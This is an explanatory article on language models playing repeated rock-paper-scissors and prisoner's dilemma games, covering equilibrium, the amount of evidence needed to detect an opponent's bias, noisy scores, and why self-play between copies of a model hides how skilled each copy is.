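# Language models against language models in repeated games: why the opponent is hard to infer

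## Repeated games, equilibrium and what it means to infer an opponent

A repeated game is a small game that the same players play for many rounds, seeing all past moves. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, has used such games since its early years. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play one for a hundred rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. More recently, researchers have used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the players.

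Opponent inference means using the record of play to predict what the other player will do next, or would do in other situations. Repeated games seem like a natural test of this ability because a player that works out how its opponent behaves can use that knowledge to score more points. Language models often pass the test against a scripted opponent, which is a program with a fixed and known rule. When two language models play each other, scores usually settle near zero or both players settle into cooperation, and the record contains little evidence that either has learned how the other plays. The opponent's moves may reveal nothing useful, or the model may interpret them badly, and the final score is the same in both cases.

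### Two games

In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a tie 0, and a loss −1, so one player can gain only what the other loses.

The prisoner's dilemma mixes conflict with common interest. Each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
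| You cooperate | 4 each | you get 1, the other gets 6 |
| You defect | you get 6, the other gets 1 | 2 each |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 3.5 per round, which is also less than they would get by cooperating.

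*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs, with 24 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and 16 of the prisoner's dilemma. A player's total therefore lies between −24 and 24 in rock-paper-scissors and between 16 and 96 in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players moving at random would each average 0 per round in rock-paper-scissors and 3.25 in the prisoner's dilemma, or 52 points over 16 rounds. These baselines depend on the payoffs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used rock-paper-scissors payoffs of 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so random play earns about 0.67 per round.

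### Best response, exploitability and equilibrium

The history is the record of both players' moves and payoffs in the rounds already played. A round of rock-paper-scissors can end in nine ways, so ten rounds allow about 3.5 billion histories (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023, *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*). A complete strategy for the repeated game specifies a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history. A match follows only one history, so someone watching it can't see a player's off-path behaviour, which is what the player would have done after the others.

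A mixed strategy is a rule that picks each move with a stated probability. R226Bot, one of the 43 tournament programs that Lanctot and colleagues assembled, plays 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors regardless of the history. Against it, rock wins 60 percent of the time and loses 20 percent, for an average of +0.4 per round. Scissors averages 0 and paper −0.4. Playing rock every round is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy.

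Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent would gain over its equilibrium payoff. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium payoff is zero, so R226Bot's exploitability is 0.4 per round, or nearly 10 points over 24 rounds. A program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 per round and would lose all 1,000 rounds of a tournament match to an opponent that knew its rule. RotateBot, another of the 43, would also lose every round to such an opponent because it cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order. It uses each move exactly a third of the time, so balanced move frequencies alone do not make a player hard to exploit. A player is near equilibrium only if even the best-informed opponent could gain only a little against it.

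A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection, since a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 2 points to 1. The algebra confirms it. If a player cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the player's average payoff is 2 − p + 4q − pq, which falls as p rises whatever q may be. (Georgousis and colleagues print 2 + p + 4q − 3pq. That is a slip, because it gives a lone cooperator 3 points where the rules give 1.)

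Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed moves, because every fixed move has a reply that beats it. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then

- rock earns s − p on average,
- paper earns r − s,
- scissors earns p − r.

If all three probabilities are one third, all three averages are zero. Any mixture of the moves also averages zero, and so does any rule for choosing them from the history. Neither player can improve on zero against uniform play, so uniform play on both sides is an equilibrium.

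Uniform play by both players is also the only equilibrium. The average payoffs of the opponent's three possible replies always sum to zero, so if they are not all zero, at least one is positive. A player who departs from uniform play therefore gives the opponent a profitable reply. But no equilibrium can leave one side with a profit, because the losing side could switch to uniform play and get back to zero.

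Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved the general condition behind this result, which is that every move a player uses in equilibrium must be an optimal reply to what the others are doing. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors uses all three moves, so all three must be equally good replies. Scores against a uniform player therefore can't measure opponent inference, because a perfect forecaster and a program that plays rock every round have the same expected score. Uniform play also fails to exploit a predictable opponent. Over 24 rounds against an opponent that always plays rock, a uniform player has an expected score of zero, while a player who has spotted the pattern can score up to 24 points but must become predictable to do so.

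If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know that the match ends after round 16, nothing they do in that round can affect a later one, so both defect. Round 15 then can't affect round 16, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they don't know which round is last, cooperation can be an equilibrium. A "grim" player cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects in every later round. Against a grim player, a cooperator earns 4 every round, while a defector earns 6 once and at most 2 per round after that. With these payoffs, two grim players are in equilibrium, cooperating throughout, whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash drew the distinction between a known and an open ending in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. The distinction matters here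 because the game description that Georgousis and colleagues print doesn't give the number of rounds. Whether steady cooperation in their matches counts as a departure from equilibrium depends on what the players believe about when the match ends.

Exploitability reliably measures harm only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which is not the case here. The best response to an unconditional cooperator earns 6 per round, compared with 2 in the one-round equilibrium, so the cooperator's exploitability is 4 per round, and the cooperator suffers for it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best response to it over 16 rounds is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 66 points, compared with an equilibrium total of 32. Tit-for-tat therefore has a large exploitability of 34 points over the game, yet it earns 61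 points itself.

### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Writers call these games and matches symmetric in at least three senses.

From here on, a "symmetric game" is one in which both players face the same payoffs, so that swapping seats changes nothing. Both games qualify. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so the game is not symmetric. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, point out that its two roles become equivalent only if you also swap one player's moves.

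A game can also be symmetric in its moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if we rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock for both players at once, every payoff stays the same. Cooperation and defection can't be interchanged in this way. Tewolde and colleagues note that in games built like rock-paper-scissors, uniform play is the only pair of strategies that such a renaming leaves unchanged. Nash had shown that every finite game has an equilibrium that all of its symmetries leave unchanged. Uniform play must therefore be an equilibrium in these games, and no arithmetic is needed to show it.

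Georgousis and colleagues tested a variant in which paper against rock wins or loses 3 points instead of 1. They describe the altered game as no longer symmetric, which is true of the moves but not of the players, who by their own definition still face the same payoff rule. The equilibrium becomes 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors. R226Bot plays this mix, so it would be unexploitable in this game, although it is easy to exploit in the ordinary one.

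Finally, the same model may play both sides. This is called self-play, as opposed to cross-play between two different models. Either can occur whether or not the game is symmetric, so one model can play both roles in matching pennies and two different models can play a symmetric game. The two players in self-play may still differ, since the experimenter can give the copies different instructions, as Georgousis and colleagues did in many of their matches.

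### How a language model plays

A language model receives text and continues it, so the experimenter has to turn the game into text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) write the payoffs as rules, then combine the rules, the history so far and a question about the next move in one prompt. Each model gets its own version and answers without seeing the other's move for that round. The experimenters then add both moves and both scores to the history and send the longer prompt, for ten rounds in all. The model itself does not change between rounds, so it can learn about its opponent only by rereading the history each time.

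Wording matters more for language models than for ordinary programs, because words such as "rock" and "cooperate" appear often in training text and a model may favour one for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Akata and colleagues therefore called the two moves F and J, and *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a similar recoding of rock, paper and scissors. Georgousis and colleagues kept the usual names in their basic games and changed them in separate variants.

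A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each token from a probability distribution. The sampling temperature reshapes that distribution. Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?* that a temperature below one makes the likeliest tokens likelier, a temperature above one evens out the probabilities, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. Suppose a model answers with a single token and puts 50 percent on rock and 25 percent on each alternative. At temperature 1 it plays that mixed strategy. At 0.7 the share of rock rises to about 57 percent, and at zero the model plays rock every time it sees that prompt. Its moves may still vary over a match, because the history in the prompt keeps growing.

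The player is therefore the model together with its settings. Akata and colleagues used temperature zero and one-token answers. Georgousis and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 but took the most likely token when extracting the final move. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, sent the same prompt many times at a temperature above zero and inferred a mixed strategy from how often each answer appeared. Some commercial services don't let users set the temperature.

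Many experiments also let the model write out its reasoning before it moves. This lets it look for patterns, but it also adds variation, because different reasoning can lead to different moves. Georgousis and colleagues compared a bare request for a move with prompts that ask for step-by-step analysis or several perspectives, though they capped output at 50 tokens, a few dozen words. In some matches they sampled three or five answers per round and played the most common one. Voting this way makes a player's moves more consistent, and it also shifts any mixed strategy towards its most probable move.

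Foster distinguishes choosing the right probabilities for a mixed strategy from producing moves that follow them. A model can do one without the other. For example, it might correctly state that each move in rock-paper-scissors should have a one-third chance, then open with rock in every match.

### From history to move

Opponent inference breaks into steps in much the same way. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, lay out a chain for a two-move game of hide-and-seek, and it carries over directly to rock-paper-scissors:

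1. Read the history. The opponent has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock.
2. Forecast the next move. If the cycle holds, paper comes next.
3. Compute the best response. Scissors beats paper.
4. Make the move. The model answers "scissors".

The payoff comes after all four steps, so it shows only their end result. A model can misread the history and still win, as a random guess does a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors. It can also correctly predict paper and then play rock, out of confusion about the rules or habit. Xie and colleagues stress that a good score alone doesn't show that a model has inferred what its opponent believes, because simpler regularities, such as which move has scored best so far, may be enough. The intermediate steps usually go unrecorded because ordinary play doesn't require a model to state its forecast. An experimenter has to ask for one,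 as Akata and colleagues did when they had a model predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

A low score is just as ambiguous. A total near zero in rock-paper-scissors may mean that the model failed at any of the four steps, or that it carried out all of them correctly against a uniform opponent. Against such an opponent, the right forecast is one third for each move, and every reply is a best response.

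In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, predicting how the opponent would react to a move is more useful than predicting its next move, because defection is the best response in a single round whatever the opponent does. Defecting throughout a 16-round match earns 96 points against an unconditional cooperator and 36 against a grim player, while steady cooperation earns 64 against either. A model therefore needs to know which opponent it has, but it can't tell the two apart from a history in which nobody has defected.

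## How little a near-equilibrium opponent reveals

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who reads opponents well can gain from one who strays slightly from uniform play. A short calculation shows that this gain is small and takes many rounds to detect.

### Gain and evidence

Suppose the opponent plays rock with probability 1/3 + d and the other two moves with probability 1/3 − d/2 each, in every round, regardless of the history. The best response is paper, which earns (1/3 + d) − (1/3 − d/2) = 1.5d per round. If d is 0.1, the opponent plays rock 43 percent of the time and paper earns 0.15 points per round.

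Suppose an observer starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the opponent plays uniformly and that it has exactly this bias of 0.1. Each rock multiplies the odds in favour of the bias by 1.3, because rock is 1.3 times as likely under the bias as under uniform play. Each paper or scissors multiplies them by 0.85. In natural logarithms, a rock adds 0.2624 to the log odds and any other move subtracts 0.1625. If the bias is real, the average round adds 0.4333 × 0.2624 − 0.5667 × 0.1625, or about 0.0216.

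This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If the opponent really plays each move with probability p, and the rival hypothesis gives that move probability u, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/u) over the moves. Its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the rock-heavy opponent the sum is

(1/3 + d) ln(1 + 3d) + (2/3 − d) ln(1 − 1.5d),

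which is close to 2.25d² when d is small. Odds of 20 to 1 take ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the reader needs roughly 1.33/d² rounds.

| Bias d | Share of rock | Gain per round | Evidence per round (nats) | Rounds to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.30 | 0.09 | about 33 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.15 | 0.0225 | about 133 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 0.075 | 0.0056 | about 530 |

Halving an opponent's bias halves the gain from exploiting it but quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it. With a smaller bias, each move shifts the odds by less, and fewer of the moves shift them in the right direction.

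The exact formula gives slightly longer typical waits of 36, 139 and 545 rounds, but individual matches vary. After 133 rounds against an opponent with a bias of 0.1, the odds are still below 20 to 1 in about half of all matches, and in about one match in ten the history favours uniform play.

An opponent who always plays rock is much easier to identify. Each rock is three times as likely under that rule as under uniform play, so three rounds give odds of 27 to 1, and the other player can then win every round by playing paper. A model that beats such a program has shown that it can detect an obvious pattern, but it may still be unable to detect a slight bias.

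### The smallest bias worth learning

A player who waits for 20-to-1 odds that the opponent favors rock before switching to paper can exploit the bias only in the rounds that remain. The bias must therefore be large enough to detect before the match ends. Detecting it with half the match left requires a bias about 1.4 times as large as one that takes the whole match to detect.

| Rounds in the match | Smallest bias found by the end | Share of rock | Bias found by half-time | Points won in the second half |
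|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.24 | 57% | 0.33 | 6 |
| 300 | 0.067 | 40% | 0.094 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 37% | 0.052 | 39 |

Georgousis and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lanctot and colleagues used these match lengths. In the shortest matches, an opponent can play rock in more than half of its rounds without a careful player becoming sure of the bias before the match ends. A player needs about 20 rounds to detect the bias of R226Bot, the tournament program that plays scissors 60 percent of the time. In a 24-round match, that leaves four rounds to exploit it, for a gain of 1.6 points, while a player who knew the program's rule from the start could gain nearly 10. Over 1,000 rounds, the player who had to detect the bias would gain more than 390 of a possible 400 points.

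A player need not wait for odds of 20 to 1 before acting on a guess. Against a fixed opponent, guessing doesn't lower the player's expected score if the opponent turns out to be uniform. *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) includes the code of a program that counts the opponent's moves and always counters the most frequent one. But early counts are unreliable. If the opponent has a bias of 0.1 toward rock, rock should come up an average of 5.2 times in the first 12 rounds, compared with 4 for a uniform opponent. A player who wrongly concludes that the opponent favors paper will play scissors and lose an average of 0.15 points per round, instead of gaining 0.15 by playing paper.

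The 20-to-1 standard is more relevant for judging whether a player has learned anything. In a short match against a mildly biased opponent, a model that correctly reports finding no pattern may play identically to one that never looked for a pattern.

How much this applies to matches between language models depends on how close the models come to equilibrium. Foster found most of the tested models exploitable even with a random-number tool.

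### Noise in the score

Scores are no easier to interpret than histories. When one player chooses uniformly at random, each round brings +1, 0 or −1 with equal probability, a variance of 2/3. Over 24 rounds the variance of the total is 16, so its standard deviation is 4 points. Even a player who knows about a bias of 0.1 from the start can expect to gain at most 3.6 points from it over those rounds. That is less than one standard deviation, so the score of one match isn't enough to tell that player from a lucky one.

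Repeating the match reduces the noise slowly. Georgousis and colleagues played most of their pairings five times, which reduces the standard deviation of the average to about 1.8 points. A gain of the full 3.6 points would then be two standard deviations above zero. A player who needed half the match to find the bias would gain 1.8 points at best, and showing that gain equally clearly would take about 20 matches. Georgousis and colleagues link the small gains and losses in their model-against-model matches to weaker or less stable models, but over five matches, two perfectly uniform players would often average one or two points away from zero.

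Longer matches also make the gain from exploiting a bias easier to distinguish from noise, because the gain grows with the number of rounds while the noise grows only with its square root. If a player exploits a bias of 0.1 from the first round, the expected gain reaches two standard deviations after about 119 rounds. An experimenter who sees only the score therefore needs nearly as many rounds to detect the exploitation as a player needs to detect the bias from the opponent's moves.

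### Patterns that depend on the last round

So far the opponent has ignored the history, but many real players respond to it. They may repeat a winning move, or play whatever would have beaten the other player's last choice. If the next move depends on both players' moves in the previous round, there are nine situations to distinguish, and the opponent may have a different bias in each. These biases can cancel out in the overall share of each move, as they do for RotateBot.

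In a 24-round match, only 23 rounds follow another round, so the reader sees each of the nine situations fewer than three times on average. If the pattern depends on the last two rounds, there are 81 situations, and most of them never occur. Even in 300 rounds, the reader sees each of the nine situations only about 33 times. According to the first table, that is just enough to find a bias of 0.2 in each situation by the end of the match. In 1,000 rounds, the reader sees each situation about 111 times, which is enough to find a bias of 0.11.

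Strong patterns are much easier to detect if the reader is already considering the right rule. Wang and colleagues' nonadaptive programs follow a rule based on recent moves 90 percent of the time. If the other two moves split the remaining 10 percent evenly, each round supplies about 0.7 nats of evidence, and such a reader reaches odds of 20 to 1 for the rule in about five rounds. A reader with no rule in mind has to learn how the opponent plays in each of the nine situations separately. If the situations come up at random, seeing each one at least once takes about 25 rounds, even when the opponent never deviates from its rule.

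An opponent's habits can be easier to infer when each move is described by its relation to an earlier one. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) analyses 218 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs, and classifies moves by whether they beat, lose to or repeat an earlier move. A player who tends to "move up" from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors to rock then has one habit instead of three, and every round counts as evidence about it. This advantage disappears if the opponent's habits after rock and after paper differ.

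Programmers in the 1999 contest had the same difficulty. In the thread that Billings started, entrant Jason Hutchens described the remedy as falling back. The program predicts from as much of the history as it can, discards some of it when it can't make a prediction, and plays randomly once none is left. Over 24 rounds, a cautious program of this kind would spend much of its time playing randomly or predicting from very little of the history.

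### The price of considering more patterns

Considering more hypotheses lets a player recognise more kinds of opponent, but it also requires more evidence. Three rocks in a row favour "always rock" over uniform play by 27 to 1. If "always paper" and "always scissors" were equally plausible beforehand, the odds that the opponent is repeating a fixed move are only 9 to 1, because a uniform opponent makes three identical moves in one out of nine three-round matches. A fourth rock raises the odds to 27 to 1.

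When the opponent plays uniformly at random, a particular wrong hypothesis will reach odds of 20 to 1 over uniform play in at most one match in twenty. A reader who checks 100 hypotheses at that standard could therefore raise as many as five false alarms per match on average. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at one in twenty means requiring odds of 2,000 to 1 for each hypothesis, which takes about two and a half times as much evidence. For a bias of 0.1, this increases the wait from 133 rounds to nearly 340.

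Lanctot and colleagues saw a false pattern of this sort when they measured each player's exploitability by finding the program that did best against it. No program can beat a uniform player on average, but the best of the 43 programs seemed to beat theirs by 9.31 points per 1,000-round match. They attribute this to picking the maximum of many noisy estimates and to computers generating random numbers deterministically.

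Similar hypotheses also make inference harder, because an observer has to distinguish the right strategy from its nearest rival, not just from uniform play. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had models watch 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and name each player's strategy from a list of 19. One player used half paper, a third scissors and a sixth rock. Distinguishing that mix from uniform play at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 34 rounds. Distinguishing it from another mix on the list, half paper and a quarter each of the other moves, takes about 106, but the models saw at most the latest 50. OpenAI's o3, the best of the three models tested and since superseded, made accurate forecasts after roughly 40 to 60 rounds, but it named both players' strategies correctly in only 41.5 percent of rounds. Some of that shortfall may be due to the model, but an ideal statistician with the same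 50 rounds would also have been unsure.

Experience with similar opponents can make up for missing data, because the player already knows which patterns to expect. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on matches among 30 of their programs, and it predicted those programs' moves correctly 69 percent of the time. In matches among the 13 programs it had never seen, it was right 56 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. A language model may have learned similar patterns from its training text, for instance that people like to open with rock, but these help only if the opponent has the same habits.

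A cautious player can also check whether there is anything to exploit before looking for a particular pattern. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) proposes playing the equilibrium strategy for a while, testing whether the opponent is doing the same, and exploiting only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The test compares the frequency of each move with its equilibrium frequency. It also counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same move, to check whether successive moves are independent. Counting runs reduces the many possible dependencies between rounds to a single number, so it needs much less data than a table of nine situations, but it misses patterns that leave the number of runs unchanged.

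Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. It rejected uniform play for 195 of them, 168 of those on the basis of runs alone. Ganzfried concludes that the other 305, or 61 percent, were playing uniformly, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. Fifty rounds against an opponent with a bias of 0.1 provide only about 1.1 nats of evidence, or odds of 3 to 1, and the frequency half of the test would detect such a player only about one time in six. Many of the 305 may have had biases that 50 rounds were too few to reveal.

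### People against fixed mixed strategies

*Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2003; journal version 2004) tested how well people manage this. In the experiment, 102 students played 200 rounds of a game in which both players choose Left or Right. The row player wins 1 point from the column player if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each plays Left two-thirds of the time. Each student's opponent was a computer that played Left with a fixed probability, one of ten values between 19 and 91 percent. The students knew they would face the same opponent throughout, but not that it was a computer or how it chose.

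The evidence formula is the same in this game. An opponent who plays Left with probability 2/3 + d gives about 2.25d² nats of evidence per round, so an ideal reader can detect a deviation of about 8 percentage points in 200 rounds. The students needed a somewhat larger deviation. On average, they moved clearly towards the best response and earned reliably more than the equilibrium payoff when the computer was more than 15 points from equilibrium. When it was closer, most of them earned no more than chance could explain.

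The gap between the students and the ideal reader may be smaller than it looks. Apart from one almost exactly at equilibrium, the closest settings were 59 and 75 percent, about 8 points away, and the next were 51 and 83 percent, about 16 points away. The students' true limit could lie anywhere between 8 and 16 points from equilibrium. Shachat and Swarthout also judged earnings over the last 100 rounds. At an 8-point setting, even a student who best-responded in every one of those rounds would have passed a test at the 5 percent level only about half the time.

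People varied widely around these averages, and a shortage of evidence doesn't explain all of the variation. Some column players failed to profit from a computer that played Left only about 30 percent of the time, a deviation that an ideal reader would detect in about ten rounds. Part of the reason may be that a column player gains 2 points per round for each unit by which the opponent overplays Left, and only 1 for each unit by which it underplays Left. But row players facing a computer that overplayed Left had the same weaker incentive, and all of them responded well once it played Left more than 80 percent of the time.

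Shachat and Swarthout fitted a model in which older rounds count for less in a player's beliefs. For the median student in each role, a round kept about 85 percent of its weight from one round to the next. At that rate, the whole history carries about as much weight as seven new rounds. A player with an effective memory this short can react to a large bias in the opponent's play but can't accumulate enough evidence to detect a small one. A language model that rereads the complete history before each move doesn't have to discount older rounds this way, but it may still not use all of the history in its prompt, just as the students discounted rounds that were still displayed on their screens.

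### When the bias is zero

As d, the opponent's distance from the equilibrium mix, goes to zero, the gain from predicting its moves disappears and the number of rounds needed to detect the deviation grows without limit. At d = 0, the best and worst forecasters earn the same on average. Georgousis and colleagues included a scripted opponent that plays the equilibrium mix, and every model scored near zero against it, although the same models' scores varied widely against a program that repeats a cycle.

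Whether an equilibrium opponent separates good players from bad ones depends on the game. It does in the prisoner's dilemma, where the scripted equilibrium player always defects and the other player loses a point each time it cooperates. Most models scored about 30 of the 32 points available over 16 rounds, while Mistral Large averaged as little as 18.6 with one kind of prompt.

When every reply to an equilibrium opponent earns the same on average, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player also has no reason to keep its own play balanced. In *How do people play against Nash opponents in games* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008), 60 students each played one of two games with a mixed equilibrium, one of them called the Left-Right game. They played each other for 23 rounds, then unknowingly played computers using the exact equilibrium mix for the remaining 177. In the last 100 rounds, 41 of the 60 chose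 their moves in proportions that differed significantly from their own equilibrium mix, and a few column players in the Left-Right game chose the same side nearly every time. The successive choices of 26 students were not independent, mostly because they stuck with one move for too long. None of this lowered their expected earnings, because the computers kept to the equilibrium mix whatever the students did, but an opponent that adapted could have exploited these patterns.

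## When the opponent is adapting too, or is a copy

The opponents discussed so far follow one rule for the whole match. Another language model also receives the history and may change its play in response. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the same model, which sees the same rounds from the other player's position. In either case, two players can finish with equal scores even though each would be easy to exploit.

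### Copies in lockstep

Suppose a model plays both sides of a symmetric game and always answers a given prompt with the same move, as it should at temperature zero. The experimenter writes each prompt from that player's point of view, using "you" for the player and "the opponent" for the other side. In round 1 both prompts contain only the rules, so they are identical and the copies make the same move. Because the game is symmetric, their payoffs are also equal. Each copy's list of its own moves is then the same as its list of the opponent's, so the prompts for round 2 are identical too, and the copies make the same move again. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the copies match throughout the game.

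If two copies of a model make identical moves in each round, every round of rock-paper-scissors is a tie. A model that always plays rock scores 0 against its copy, as does one that analyses the history in depth. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur, so each copy ends a 16-round match with 32 points plus 2 for every round of mutual cooperation. Neither copy ever observes how the other responds to one-sided defection.

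Forecasting doesn't help either copy in rock-paper-scissors. If the model forecasts rock and answers with paper, its copy has made the same forecast and also plays paper. A definite forecast is wrong every time the model acts on it, while a random guess would be right a third of the time. In the history, the two copies always make the same move, but neither can use this pattern to win because matching moves tie. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that trusted this pattern would cooperate, since each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect.

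Small differences between their prompts can make two copies of a model play differently. A label such as "Player 1" makes the prompts differ from the start, and so does a history that always lists the same player's moves first. Georgousis and colleagues also gave the two players different instructions in many matches. In matching pennies the players have different goals, so their prompts can't be identical. Even identical prompts sometimes get different answers at temperature zero, because rounding in the arithmetic can change which of two nearly equal tokens scores higher. The copies may still make the same moves for a while, but once their moves differ, one history shows a win where the other shows a loss, and the proof no longer applies.

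### Copies that sample

At a higher temperature, two copies with the same prompt draw their moves independently from the same mixed strategy. If they play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, both play rock with probability r², and the chance of a tie is r² + p² + s². This chance is lowest, at 1/3, when all three moves are equally likely. A model that plays one move 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each ties with its copy in 66 percent of rounds.

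Lowering the temperature makes ties between copies more frequent. The model from the first section, which puts 50 percent on rock and 25 percent each on paper and scissors, would tie with its copy 37.5 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 42 percent at 0.7, and every time at temperature 0. Taking the most likely token as the final move, as Georgousis and colleagues did, also makes ties more likely between copies with the same prompt.

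These figures assume that both copies use the same mix. Once one of them wins a round, their histories differ, and their mixes may too. The chance of a tie is then the sum, over the three moves, of one copy's probability of playing that move times the other's.

If the mix doesn't depend on the history, the 80-10-10 model ties with its copy about 16 times on average in a 24-round match, compared with 8 times for two uniform players. Its score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points instead of 4. An opponent that always played paper would take nearly 17 points from this model on average, yet in self-play the model's scores stay closer to zero than those of two players using the uniform equilibrium strategy. Scores unusually close to zero can therefore be a sign of heavily biased play.

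The average score in self-play does not measure skill. If both copies play under the same conditions, they have the same expected score. In rock-paper-scissors the two scores also sum to zero, so each copy's expected score is zero, however well or badly the model reads its opponent.

### Two learners

Now suppose that both players adapt by a simple rule, which is to play whatever beats the opponent's last move. If A opens with rock and B with scissors, the match goes as follows:

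| Round | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | A |
| 2 | rock | paper | B |
| 3 | scissors | paper | A |
| 4 | scissors | rock | B |
| 5 | paper | rock | A |
| 6 | paper | scissors | B |

Round 7 repeats round 1, so a 24-round match contains four of these six-round cycles. Over the match, each player uses every move eight times, wins 12 rounds and loses 12. The final score and the move counts are what we would expect on average from two uniform players. But anyone who knew B's rule would win every round after the first. After playing rock, for example, they would know that B plays paper next, so they would play scissors. B would answer scissors with rock, so they would then play paper.

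The cycle contains all six ways a round can end without a tie, so the players enter it whenever their first round has a winner. If they open with the same move, they again match each other's moves and tie every round.

This pattern leaves plenty of evidence, unlike a slight bias. B's rule is as easy to confirm as "always rock", with odds of 27 to 1 over uniform play after three rounds. Two uniform players would go 24 rounds without a tie only about once in 17,000 matches. The players in the cycle miss this evidence because they look only at the last move.

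If A does work out the rule, it starts winning every round, and its own moves now repeat in the order rock, scissors, paper. If B can also learn, it can spot that order and begin to play the move that beats A's next one. A then loses every round, because its forecast was correct only until B reacted to it.

The evidence A has already collected slows its recovery. Say A assumes that B follows the rule 90 percent of the time and has seen the rule hold for 12 rounds. The odds for the rule over uniform play are then about 150,000 to 1. Each round in which B breaks the rule multiplies those odds by 0.15, so B has to break it seven times before uniform play looks more likely. A could recover sooner by giving recent rounds more weight, as Shachat and Swarthout's students did, but it would then miss slight biases.

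An opponent that adapts may still be predictable, because the way it adapts may stay the same while its moves change. Xie and colleagues built such opponents for their hide-and-seek game. Some estimate what the model tends to do, and others also reason about how the model learns. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the probability of these opponents' next moves. Its typical error was about 11 percentage points when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, and about 23 points on the same decisions when it didn't. The recorded moves were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from knowing what kind of learner had produced them. Part of the difficulty was that the model had always received these details in training. After a further round of training that left them out of half the examples, the error without them fell to about 18 points, compared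 with 22 after a round that included them in every example.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

Economists have studied whether rational players who learn about each other must end up in equilibrium. In the standard model, each player starts with a probability for every strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, and always plays a best response to them. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history, so it can itself involve learning.

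Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to forecast each other accurately and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, provided their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. The simplest way to meet this condition, known as a "grain of truth", is for each player to give the opponent's true strategy some positive initial probability, however small.

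A player's forecasts will eventually become accurate even if it gives the opponent's true strategy only a small starting probability, w. Its beliefs then give any history at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. However long the match, the player's expected total log loss therefore exceeds that of perfect forecasts by at most ln(1/w) nats, which is 13.8 nats if w is one in a million. Mistaking an opponent with a bias of exactly 0.1 towards rock for a uniform one adds about 0.0216 nats per round, so the player can be that wrong in at most about 640 rounds on average. A match of 24 rounds may end long before the forecasts become accurate.

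Once both players forecast each other's play correctly and best-respond to their forecasts, neither can gain by changing strategy. They may still be wrong about what the other would do in situations that never arise, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that their play is almost the same as in some equilibrium, or something very near one.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) found that the grain of truth condition is much harder to satisfy than it seems. In many games, if the players' beliefs are broad enough not to favour particular outcomes in advance, each player's best response is a strategy that the other had ruled out.

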